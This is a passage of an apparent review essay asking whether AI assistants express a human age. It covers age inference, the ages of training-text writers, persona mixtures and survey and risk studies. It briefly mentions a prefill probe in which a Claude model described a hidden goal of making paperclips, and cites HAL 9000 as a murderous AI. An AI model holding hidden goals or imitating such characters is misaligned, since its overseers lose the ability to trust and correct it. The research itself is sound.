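*PART* (2022) describes a model that learns to represent authors' writing. When the researchers combined blog posts by people of the same age and plotted the results, the ages formed three clusters: teenagers, young people and the middle-aged. Estimates for individuals are rougher. van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill (2020), in *Too good to be true?*, predicted the ages of people who wrote abusive text with an error of about 10 years, which they considered poor compared with earlier work on other kinds of text.

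Language models can also guess age from text that never states it. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described their own age, sex or background, then had the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B guess each person's age bracket from the remaining messages.

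| Age | People | Share the model placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| 45 or over | 59 | 0% |

Overall, the model chose the right age bracket for about 52% of people, compared with 40% for always guessing 25 to 34. Its explanations suggest that it treated an interest in modern technology as a sign of youth, so it placed people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger brackets. But anyone who has to name the most likely bracket will rarely choose one that contains only 6% of people, so the model could have missed all 59 people over 45 even if it gave each of them a sensible chance of being that old.

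*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that six leading models also misjudged writers' ages when their style was unusual for their age, though it used only three texts. The mistake is understandable because older people often write more formally, and a model that has learned this will tend to overestimate the age of a 17-year-old who writes formally.

It is less clear whether models keep an internal record of a person's age. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict attributes of the user. The probes were highly accurate, and their accuracy increased in later layers of the model. The researchers took the increase as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the words of the conversation. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined four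 well-known probing studies, including one on users' demographics, by estimating how well the input text alone predicts the same things. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. An accurate probe is therefore not enough to show that a model computes and stores the user's age. A model's predictions could also depend on age-related wording without the model doing so.

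### Whose ages are in the training text

Developers rarely know how old the writers of their training text were. Some figures exist for Wikipedia, which developers use to train language models (Pew Research Center, 2026). Wikipedia's article *Wikipedia community* cites a 2010 study in which the average contributor was in their mid-20s. *Now Available* (Price, 2011) reports on the Wikimedia Foundation's April 2011 survey of more than 5,000 editors. Around that time, about 13% of editors were under 17. These figures are old, but much of the text is too. Someone who edited Wikipedia at 24 in 2011 is almost 40 now, but a model trained on those edits learns from what she wrote at 24.

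People who talk to chatbots may be young too. About 77% of Zaman and Garimella's participants were under 35, though these were paid volunteers in only four countries. Chatbot users' ages matter because developers reuse such conversations in training. Minder and colleagues, for example, took 90% of their post-training prompts from a public collection of chats. Writers of books and newspapers are presumably older on average.

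An age group's influence on the model depends on how many words it contributed, and a retired columnist may have published more than a hundred teenagers put together. Filtering can also change the balance. In the 500 billion tokens that Minder and colleagues used, a classifier labelled 5.5% as coming from harmful documents. If young people write more than their share of insults and threats, a developer who removes such documents shifts the remaining text toward older writers and probably makes it milder.

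The ambition in a text often reflects the age of the person described rather than the age of the writer. A 65-year-old historian may spend 600 pages on Alexander the Great, who had conquered the Persian Empire before he turned 30. To predict the next sentence, a model has to capture both what Alexander would do and how an elderly historian would describe it. Marks and colleagues make the same point about their story of the lukewarm reference, which requires a model of both characters and of the story's implied author. Histories and novels dwell on people who wanted power, and biographers seldom write about someone content to run a small farm. The training text may therefore contain much more ambition than its writers had.

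It is uncertain how much of this ambition would reach the Assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into components that researchers can often interpret. They compared a small Google model in three situations: answering as the Assistant, playing an assigned role such as an English teacher or a dog, and writing a story. In the middle layer of the three they studied, the Assistant shared 44 components with the roles and only 7 with the stories. People who speak for themselves, in letters or forum posts, may therefore shape the Assistant more than people whom others write about. However, in the *Story Imprinting* experiment, the Assistant adopted traits from characters in short stories, at least when researchers trained the model on those stories last.

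### Adding up the ages

If a model predicts text well, its replies should reflect every age the speaker might be, in proportion to how likely each is. For each age group a, multiply the probability that the speaker belongs to that group by the probability that someone in it would give the reply, then add up the results:

P(reply | context) = Σₐ P(a | context) × P(reply | a, context)

The vertical bar means "given". *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version, in which a stands for the speaker's whole state of mind, including emotions, beliefs and goals, and an integral replaces the sum. The training text doesn't label these states, but Kang and colleagues argue that a base model still approaches this mixture, because reducing the training penalty brings its predictions closer to what people write.

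Suppose a forum post asks whether to take a safe or a risky option, and a model has to predict somebody's answer. These numbers are invented:

| Age | Weight before any clue | Chance of choosing the risky option | Chance of mentioning grandchildren | Weight after the mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–29 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 30–54 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 55 or over | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

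Without any clue to the writer's age, the chance of a risky answer is 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.30, or about 0.50. If the writer has mentioned having grandchildren, the weights change. Multiplying each weight by the chance of such a mention gives 0.005, 0.0175 and 0.06, which add up to 0.0825. Dividing each by this total gives the new weights in the last column, and the chance of a risky answer falls to about 0.35. This change in the model's answers is temporary, and the chance will rise again if the next post mentions a school exam.

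A clue to age has to bear on the person whose words the model is predicting. If a user mentions her grandchildren to an assistant, that is strong evidence of her age but weak evidence of the assistant's. On a forum, the same remark might be some evidence of the age of the person who replies, because people of similar ages often talk to each other.

### One age per conversation, or a blend throughout

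An overall rate of 0.50 could arise in two ways. A model might in effect adopt one age for each whole conversation, so that half of its conversations come from a young speaker and 15% from one aged 55 or over. Or it might blend the ages for every question, as if a new person from the crowd answered each time. Someone who asked only one question per conversation could not distinguish the two.

A second question can help distinguish a model that keeps one age from a model that blends the ages throughout. If the model keeps one age, a risky first answer is evidence that the speaker is young. The weights on the three ages become 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09, and the chance of a second risky answer rises to 0.53. After a safe first answer, the chance of a risky second answer is 0.48. If the model blends the ages, that chance is 0.50 whatever the first answer was.

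The difference between 0.53 and 0.48 is a correlation of about 0.05, so researchers would need roughly 3,500 two-question conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Longer conversations would make it much easier to detect. With 20 questions per conversation, the number of risky answers in each would have a standard deviation of 3.1 if the model kept one age and 2.2 if it blended several.

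Base models seem able to keep to one speaker when the text gives them enough information about that speaker. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) asked a base model to talk about itself and collected about 10,000 life stories. One narrator was 23 and grew up in Queens. Another was in their 60s and remembered going to school hungry. When the researchers put one of these stories before survey questions, the model's answers were up to 18% closer to the distribution of real Americans' answers than with earlier methods, and up to 27% better on measures of consistency.

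A base model does not necessarily settle on an age before it starts writing. Kang and colleagues point out that a short description fits many different people, so two runs from the same description can produce speakers with conflicting traits. Researchers who want a trait to last have to keep it in the text that the model sees. A base model that has just given a risky answer may continue as a younger person would, but only because that answer is now part of the context.

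Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, tested whether a model's answers within one conversation are consistent with each other in the way one person's are. A person who cares a great deal about dominating others, for example, is unlikely to rate kindness to others highly. They gave six models, all old by now, a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values 300 times for each kind of instruction, and compared the results with those of 53,472 people. With ordinary instructions, the correlations between the models' answers did not match the human pattern. They matched it closely when the instructions described a value the speaker held, such as obeying all rules and laws. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) also found a human-like structure in simulated populations whose instructions specified values.

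Ordinary instructions therefore did not make these models adopt a different human-like persona in each conversation. This is evidence against a model that switches between ages, but it fits a model that blends them. It fits a model that always imitates the same age equally well, because an age that never varies can't produce correlations.

Even if a model's answers correlated, age might not be the reason. Bold people differ from timid people of the same age, so a model that switched between personalities would show the same pattern. Moon and colleagues also found that one small model tended to repeat answer options it had already chosen, which made it look more consistent. The evidence for age would be better if conversations with riskier answers also showed other marks of youth, such as a stronger wish to impress people.

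### From many speakers to one Assistant

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends this reasoning to post-training. In their account, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, including many guesses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example is then evidence that shifts weight toward the guesses that predicted the approved reply. The result is still a distribution, so Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona in all contexts.

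If they are right, post-training could change the Assistant's age even if none of the training replies mentioned age. Suppose 10% of the youngest group in the example would write a patient, careful reply, and 30% of each older group would. Training on such replies would change the groups' weights from 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 to 0.25, 0.53 and 0.23 (rounded). The chance of a risky answer would fall from 0.50 to about 0.45, very close to the rate for people aged 30 to 54, although almost half the weight would be on other ages.

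Marks and colleagues cite a similar effect with historical period. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by giving the number of US states as 38. Training on a narrow habit of speech had changed the period in which the speaker seemed to live, so it is plausible that training on a habit such as patience could change how old the speaker seems.

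If the Assistant instead consists of fragments of many speakers, it might take its caution from elderly doctors and its enthusiasm for new projects from founders in their twenties. The formula uses the same weights for every question, but this combination would need different weights for risk and for ambition. By the standard set out at the start, that would count against the mixture hypothesis, even though every fragment came from a person of some age.

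In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with other characters. They had three open-weight models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, recorded the average internal activity for each role, and looked for the main directions in which the roles differed. The largest difference ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. The default Assistant was near the consultants' end, 3% of the range from that end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% of the range from either end.

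None of these directions is simply age. In two of the models, "teenager" was near one end of the second direction, along with "amateur" and "procrastinator", and "hive" and "swarm" were at the other end, so the direction seems to separate individuals from collectives. In the third model, "teenager" and "assistant" were near the same end of another direction. The traits most similar to the Assistant are more suggestive of age, and included calm and conscientious in one model and patient and diplomatic in another. In the third, impulsive and flippant were among the least similar. People tend to become calmer and more conscientious as they age, so the Assistant may resemble a middle-aged professional more than a typical young Wikipedia editor, though some 25-year-olds have these traits too.

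Lu and colleagues found nearly the same directions in a base model, which suggests that the directions come from pretraining. But they ran the base model on text that the post-trained version had written, which weakens this evidence because similar text could produce similar activity in both models.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that personas form early. The researchers looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. Adding such a direction makes the model express more of the trait. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early in pretraining still worked on the fully post-trained model. Humour developed much later than evil, which the researchers attribute to humour requiring more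 language skill. They did not test age, but if willingness to take risks develops like these traits, post-training would strengthen or weaken something that pretraining had already built.

A model may not even have a single Assistant persona that could have an age. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the Assistant's direction separately in 31 languages in one model. On a scale where 1 means identical, its similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two separate measurements in English had a similarity of 0.97. Languages with less text on the web tended to be less similar to English. Different mixes of training text could explain this, although the researchers had no access to the training data. If the writers of Swahili web text are younger than the writers of English web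 text, the same model might seem younger in Swahili.

### A character that knows it is an AI

All of this assumes that the Assistant resembles people, but it is an AI, and post-training teaches the model this early on. A well-written AI character doesn't need a human age. Marks and colleagues expect the model to draw on the AIs in its training text. For example, when they began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded that goal.

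The formula can include such a character as one more term. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.8 to an AI character that chooses the risky option 10% of the time, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over the three human age groups as before. The chance of a risky answer is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.18. No mixture of the three ages could produce this, because even the oldest group chooses the risky option 30% of the time. A rate outside the human range would therefore be good evidence for something other than age, but one within it wouldn't show whether age alone explained it, since an AI character could happen to take risks as often as a 40-year-old.

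Developers can also write the character themselves. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written list of principles, into about 10% of their pretraining documents, adding only 0.55% to the text. Models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while models trained on them only near the end of pretraining, or never, ranked learning and creativity highest. The benefits shrank when the post-training replies did not match the character in the reflections. A developer could presumably use the same method to describe a character with a settled attitude to power and no age.

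Still, the Assistant often talks like a person. Marks and colleagues report that one Claude model explained why "our ancestors" craved sugar, and that another, running a vending machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Human writers also invented most of the AIs in the training text, and may have given them human ambitions. HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has no human age, but an assistant that imitated it would show little caution about power.

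The Assistant also can't work out every answer from knowing that it is an AI. Fictional AIs often decide whether to obey their makers, but they rarely choose between a guaranteed €80 and a 50% chance of €300. On such questions, the model may fall back on what a helpful adult would say, and that adult would have an age. The Assistant's attitude to financial risk could then be typical of a fairly ordinary human age, while its attitude to power fits no human age.

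## Tests in which a model is told its age

If pretraining has taught a model how people of different ages behave, its answers should change to match when its instructions state an age. Researchers test this by assigning the model an age, giving it a survey or a risk task, and comparing its answers with those of real people of that age. They need to check both the direction and the size of age differences, because a model could get the direction right and still make the difference far too large or too small.

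The wording of the instructions can affect the result. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of giving five models a race and a gender. The models produced fewer stereotypes and more realistic survey answers when they continued an interview in which somebody had just stated their background than when the instructions began "You are". The study did not test age, but the same could easily be true of it.

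It also matters whether the model answers about a person or as that person. Asking a model whether a described 55-year-old is cautious or bold tests its knowledge of ageing, while telling it to be that 55-year-old and offering it a gamble tests imitation. A model could correctly answer that 20-year-olds take more risks than 60-year-olds and still not choose as a 20-year-old would when told to be one.

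### Investors from 20 to 60

For *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) had a language model write 400 short descriptions of people, 100 for each decade of age from 20 to 60. One described a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who hikes in the desert and is interested in day trading. Two small open models, Llama3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, then classified each person as a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor. In a second experiment, the models played the role of each person and divided $10 between American shares and safer government bonds.

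| Age of the person described | Llama: labelled risk-averse | OLMo: labelled risk-averse | Llama: put in shares | OLMo: put in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 54% | 49% | $6.51 | $6.97 |
| 30–40 | 53% | 47% | $5.84 | $6.99 |
| 40–50 | 59% | 51% | $6.23 | $6.87 |
| 50–60 | 72% | 65% | $4.31 | $6.40 |

Both models got the direction right. Liu and colleagues did not compare the size of the effect with human data, but a rough comparison is possible. If attitudes to risk follow a bell curve, the increase in risk-averse labels between the youngest and oldest groups corresponds to a shift of 0.48 standard deviations for Llama and 0.41 for OLMo. People's self-rated willingness to take financial risks falls by about 0.34 standard deviations over three decades. With only 100 descriptions per group, the models' figures are too imprecise to show that the models exaggerate the effect of age.

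The models were roughly right about age but greatly exaggerated the effect of gender, which was given in the same descriptions. Llama labelled 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk-averse, and OLMo's figures were similar. By the same calculation, Llama's gap is about 2.3 standard deviations, or about nine times the gap in people's general self-ratings.

The timing of the change also doesn't match the human data. In the German panel, willingness to take risks differed most between the ages of 20 and 30, but the models' labels barely changed over that range and changed mostly in the fifties. Financial advisers commonly tell people nearing retirement to hold fewer shares, so the models may have learned this advice rather than how people behave. The descriptions also included jobs and hobbies, and the model that wrote them may have chosen more cautious ones for older people, so the experiment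 can't separate the effect of the stated age from the effect of those details.

In a third experiment, the models again played each person, but chose between gambles and sure sums. One gamble offered a 30% chance of $200 and otherwise paid $100. Liu and colleagues fitted the smartphone study's formula for the value of a gain, V^α. Llama's α was 1.222 for people in their twenties and 1.215 for people in their fifties, and OLMo's was 1.005 for both.

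Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, since they expected older people to avoid risk. But in the meta-analysis of choices involving money, people's risk-taking hardly changed with age either, although older people did take slightly fewer risks when only gains were at stake. The models' flat result is therefore close to the human one, but probably by accident. α was also practically the same whether the model was given a description of a man or a woman, which suggests that the descriptions had little effect on the models' choices. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) reports that models often treat small lotteries as maths problems and pick whichever option pays more on average. Choosing this way would tend to produce an α of almost exactly 1, and the instructions in this experiment even stated each gamble's average payout.

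### Loneliness, where the stereotype is wrong

Older people are stereotyped as cautious, and to some extent they are, so a model could get this right by repeating the stereotype. Loneliness is a better test because many people associate it with old age, but in several European countries young adults are lonelier than older ones.

*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) uses a 2022 survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden to compare people aged 18 to 34 with people aged 65 or over, 1,720 in total. They answered three questions, such as how often they felt left out, for a total score between 3 and 9. Three models answered the same questions while playing a member of each age group, 50 times for each of three wordings. In a separate test, the models estimated what percentage of the group would get each score, without playing a member of it.

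The table gives the older group's average minus the younger group's, so a negative number means the younger group is lonelier. Each model's first figure comes from playing the part and its second from estimating.

| Country | People | Mistral Small 4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | 0.93 / −0.08 | −0.93 / −0.37 | −0.23 / −0.95 |
| Italy | −0.89 | 1.23 / 0.05 | −0.86 / −0.31 | 0.65 / −0.85 |
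| Poland | −1.10 | 1.37 / −0.14 | −0.63 / −0.41 | 0.39 / −0.59 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | 0.03 / −0.06 | −0.74 / −0.23 | −0.47 / −0.69 |

When role-playing, Mistral portrayed older people as lonelier than younger people in three countries and showed almost no difference in Sweden. Terra got the direction of the gap wrong in Italy and Poland. Its average gap had the right sign in France and Sweden, but the sign depended on the wording of the instructions. Only DeepSeek got the direction right in every country. Its gaps in France and Italy were almost exactly right, but partly by luck, because it understated both age groups' loneliness by similar amounts.

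Terra's results in Italy show most clearly that a model can estimate a group's answers accurately and still imitate the group poorly. Older Italians scored 4.19 on average. Terra estimated 4.10 for them, but scored 5.98 when it answered as one of them. The model evidently had good information about lonely and contented Italians but did not use it in the role. However, the role required three answers and the estimate required seven percentages, so acting may not fully explain the difference. The survey's published results may also have been in Terra's training data.

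Stating the age did not reliably help. In all four countries, it moved DeepSeek's averages closer to the survey's and Mistral's further away. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) found something similar with 31 questions from the World Values Survey. When they gave two small models the age, education, religion and other details of real American respondents, one model's share of correct answers fell from 37.0% to 36.6% and the other's rose from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%.

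### Caricatures of old age

Models can also share the same mistaken idea of old age. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) had 17 models that accept images rate the pleasantness of 900 photographs on a seven-point scale, and compared the ratings with those of 822 people. When the instructions gave no age, the typical model's ratings correlated at 0.89 with people's average ratings. When the instructions described an older adult instead of a young one, 16 of the 17 models gave lower ratings on average.

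Ridoy and colleagues then checked whether the models' ratings differed by age on the same photographs as people's did. After adjusting for each photograph's overall pleasantness, they found correlations between the models' age differences and people's of −0.03 to 0.09, when a perfect model could have reached about 0.6. Yet the models' age differences correlated with one another at 0.43. On 54 pleasant photographs with sensitive content, the models' older personas gave ratings 0.85 points lower than their young ones, while older people gave ratings 0.44 points higher than younger people. Only 41 of the human raters were 60 or over, so the human figure is uncertain. Still, agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right about age, including Llama and OLMo's agreement about investors.

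In November 2025, Hong and Choi, in *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes*, asked GPT-4o and a DeepSeek chat model to describe the personality of a person at ten-year intervals from age 10 to 90. Both models described people of 60 and over as warmer but less competent than younger people, with fewer ambitions and goals. GPT-4o's words for them included "tolerant", "cautious" and "vulnerable", and its descriptions were especially low in assertiveness. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of stories written by language models, explains that portraying older people as warm but incapable is typical of benevolent ageism, which encourages pity and unwanted help rather than contempt.

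The stereotype is partly true of the wish to impress others, but a model that played a 65-year-old according to these descriptions would probably portray someone who had lost the wish to lead as well. However, a request to describe "a 70-year-old person" almost requires a generalisation, so the models might do better if asked to describe a particular 70-year-old.

Models exaggerate some age differences and understate others. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) tested the personalities of 600 people generated by a model. Extraversion and openness fell sharply with age, though they fall gradually in real populations, while neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress) did not vary with age. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025), simulated elderly consumers barely differed from middle-aged ones, and a simulated 7-year-old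 asked for coffee when tired. The researchers attribute this to training text written mostly by internet users aged about 18 to 45, an explanation that is plausible but untested. Because the errors run in both directions, shrinking all of a model's age differences would not correct them.

### From questionnaires to conduct

A model that fills in a questionnaire like a 60-year-old might not behave like one. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to act as people with strong self-regulation. The models described themselves as more self-regulated, but they took about as many risks as before in a card game where each extra card could bring a gain or a penalty.

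Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, found the opposite with a different instruction. Their models played companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company chooses Safe, which moves it forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves it forward 1.5 steps and pays more. The race ends at an unpredictable point after at least five rounds, and the company in front wins a large prize. But the winner may lose everything, and the chance of this is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe. If the maximum is 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe half the time has a 30% chance of losing everything.

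The instructions gave each company's executive one of six attitudes to risk. Changing the attitude from the most cautious to the boldest increased the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 percentage points in GPT-5-nano, 81.6 in Claude Opus 5 and 98.3 in GPT-5.6 Terra. In an earlier experiment, 341 people played the same game after a paid test of their risk preference. Their scores were practically unrelated to how often they chose Unsafe (correlation of −0.015). At every level of risk preference, people chose Unsafe 49 to 62% of the time on average.

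The human result is unsurprising, because different measures of risk-taking generally agree poorly in people. The models' result is weak evidence about whether they have a stable risk preference, since telling a model to love risk is close to telling it to choose Unsafe. A model could follow that instruction without weighing the risks. When Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the effect of a move only 22% of the time.

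An assigned age is more like Han and colleagues' instruction than like a risk label. The model has to infer caution from "you are 62" and then translate that caution into a particular move, and the effect could disappear at either step. Han and colleagues used older models that did not reason at length before answering, so an assigned trait might affect current models' behaviour more. Fish and colleagues' results offer some support for this. They gave the models no persona, but the models that rated themselves as more willing to take risks also gave people riskier advice about real dilemmas, such as whether to retrain for a new career. An assigned age that changes a current model's self-ratings may therefore also change its advice, though nobody has shown this.

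Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how 57 attributes, including age, affected the answers of small open models. A pattern learned from some questions often predicted a model's answers to new ones, but it transferred poorly to other models and, often, to reworded instructions.

Zhou and colleagues found that, in models without post-training, a trait placed in a full description of a person kept only 2 to 10% of the effect it had alone. They measured effects in log odds. Suppose that a trait alone raises the probability of a bold answer from 50% to 73%. If 5% of that effect remains, the same trait in a full description raises the probability only to about 51%. An experiment that gives a model only an age may therefore greatly overstate how much age matters when the model is also given a job, a family and a history.

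On survey questions where groups of Americans differ, Zhou and colleagues' models got the direction of the difference right only 57 to 70% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the direction found in one half of the human respondents matched the direction in the other half 95% of the time. Models that responded more strongly to personas were usually worse at matching people's answers until the researchers corrected the models' overconfidence.

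### Knowing every age and having one

A model that passed all these tests, playing a reckless 20-year-old and a careful 60-year-old equally well, would have learned the human age pattern. But stating an age puts nearly all the weight in the mixture formula on one age group, so the answers show how the model portrays that group, not how it weights the age groups when no age is stated.

Because these portrayals are inaccurate, the age implied by a model's answers can also differ by decades depending on whether they are compared with people's answers or with the model's own portrayals. Suppose that Terra, with no age stated, averaged 4.5 on the loneliness scale when answering for Italy. That is closer to the survey average for Italians over 65 (4.19) than for those under 35 (5.09), so Terra would seem old. But it is closer to Terra's average when playing young Italians (5.33) than when playing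 old ones (5.98), so by that comparison Terra would seem young.

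## What models express when no age is given

Researchers can test whether a model has a default age by giving it a human survey without assigning it an age, then checking which age group's answers are closest to its own. The first large study of this kind, in 2024, found that models' answers were closest to those of young people. Later studies have greatly weakened that conclusion.

### Leaning towards the young

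In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) gave six models 249 questions from the World Values Survey on 13 topics, such as religion, security and trust in other people. All six models are now obsolete, including GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Rewording or reordering the prompts changed the answers to 56% of the questions, so the researchers asked each question in eight ways and averaged the results.

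For each topic, they averaged people's answers within six age groups in each of 62 countries. They then reduced each group's answers to three numbers, x, y and z, which preserve most of the differences between groups, and did the same for the model. The distance between model M and age group i is the straight-line distance between two points:

d = √((x_M − x_i)² + (y_M − y_i)² + (z_M − z_i)²)

Finally, they ranked the age groups by distance from the model, nearest first, and fitted a line to the ranks. If the youngest group is nearest and the oldest is furthest, the line slopes upwards and the model leans towards the young.

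In the United States and China, the models leaned this way on most topics, though not on happiness and well-being. The lean was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria. It also varied a good deal by topic. For GPT-3.5, only 6 of the 13 topics had a reliable trend with age in either direction, even at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). Ethics and security had such a trend in all six models.

A model's answers can be closer to young people's than to older people's without being similar to either. Suppose people rate the importance of religion from 1 to 10, and the average rises steadily from 5 among the under-25s to 7.5 among the over-65s. A model that answers 1 is below the average of every age group, but its distance from each group increases steadily with age. It is 4 points from the youngest group, while the youngest and oldest groups are only 2.5 points apart.

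*The Generation Gap* acknowledges that on some questions the models were far from every age group, perhaps because training on human preferences pushes their answers to extremes. The study therefore claims only that models lean towards the young, a much weaker claim than the fixed-age hypothesis.

### Newer models disagree

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each model each of 47 questions about values and opinions 20 times and took its most common answer to each question. They then compared those answers with the answers of 50,116 people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel. A person and a model whose answers are d steps apart on a scale with R options score 1 − d/R for that question, so answers one step apart on a four-point scale score 0.75.

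Averaged over all ten models, the match was worst for the youngest and oldest people. But how well a model matches young or old people depends mainly on which model it is, so the average is weak evidence of a middle-aged Assistant. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people aged 65 or over were among the groups that models' default answers represented worst, and this too may now vary from model to model.

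Even a good match with one age group can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 and one of the Mistral models often chose the middle of the scale. A model that always did so would match whichever age group gave the most moderate answers. Wightman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it does not explain their main findings but may explain part of the pattern for these two models.

Age also seems to matter less than several other characteristics. The average match was 0.090 higher for Swedes than for Bulgarians, 0.051 higher for Protestants than for Muslims, and 0.039 higher for people who felt most comfortable on their household income than for those who felt least comfortable. The gap between Protestants and Muslims was the largest for any social characteristic, so the gaps between generations must have been smaller. These models resemble well-off, highly educated northern Europeans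 more clearly than they resemble any age group. The *Story Imprinting* result about elite universities is consistent with this.

### The age of an investor

An opinion survey combines many subjects, so a model could match one age on religion and another on risk without anyone noticing. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) used an investor questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab that gives separate scores for two things that change with age. Five questions, such as what the investor would do after a loss, give a risk score. Two more give a time score, which is higher for people who can leave their money invested longer.

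The three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, have all since been superseded. Each completed the questionnaire 100 times as "an individual investor" of no stated age, and 100 times for each of four assigned ages. These are the average scores, with risk first and time second:

| Age in the instructions | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.68 / 16.86 | 20.00 / 18.00 | 19.68 / 17.69 |
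| 20s | 29.86 / 17.96 | 24.09 / 18.00 | 23.33 / 17.46 |
| 30s | 26.97 / 17.91 | 24.00 / 18.00 | 20.31 / 17.76 |
| 40s | 23.32 / 17.01 | 22.00 / 18.00 | 20.97 / 15.45 |
| 50s | 19.87 / 12.83 | 21.05 / 15.00 | 15.20 / 14.99 |

GPT-4o's default risk score is 1.36 points from its score for the 40s and 2.29 from its score for the 30s, which implies an age in the 40s. Its default time score is also closest to its score for the 40s. Llama's default risk and time scores are both closest to its scores for the 30s. But its default risk score also falls between its scores for the 40s and 50s, so if scores change steadily from one decade to the next, it would fit the late 40s about as well.

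When no age is given, Gemini's risk score is lower than its score for the 50s, the most cautious of the four ages. Its time score is the same as for the 20s, 30s and 40s, and three points higher than for the 50s. If Gemini were imitating an investor of one age, both scores should match that age. But the investor it portrays in their 50s needs the money sooner, and those it portrays at younger ages take more risk.

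A blend of ages doesn't explain Gemini's scores either. Any blend of the four ages would have a risk score of at least 21.05. Adding investors in their 60s or 70s might lower the risk score to 20, but these older investors would presumably need their money at least as soon as investors in their 50s, so the blend's time score would fall below 18.

GPT-4o's two default scores point to the same decade, but this is weak evidence that the model expresses a fixed age. Two scores that pointed to decades at random would agree a quarter of the time, and a blend of ages explains GPT-4o's scores at least as well. Weighting the 20s, 30s, 40s and 50s at 12%, 28%, 48% and 12% reproduces both scores almost exactly. That fit isn't good evidence for a blend either, because many combinations of four weights would match just two scores.

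Gemini and GPT-4o may have imitated a moderately experienced investor of no particular age, which fits their scores better than an explanation based on age. Cho and colleagues also described the investor as having "some investing experience", with no age. Gemini then scored 20.00 and 18.00, the same as its default. GPT-4o's risk score was 24.73, almost the same as its default of 24.68, though its time score was a little higher. The default instructions call the model an investor, which already suggests some experience. Llama may not have imitated such an investor, because its risk score with some experience was 23.24, well above its default.

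### Whether an assigned age is a good yardstick

These calculations rely on each model's own portrayals of the ages, which may be inaccurate. They also assume that a model's default answers and its answers in a role come from the same source. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. They recorded the internal activity of several small open models, both when the models expressed a value without being told to and when their instructions asked for it. The two kinds of expression shared some internal components, but each also had its own. The components specific to instructions made the models more obedient in general, even in unrelated tasks such as translation. If the same is true of age, which the researchers did not test, a model told that it is 45 may differ from its default partly because it is following an instruction.

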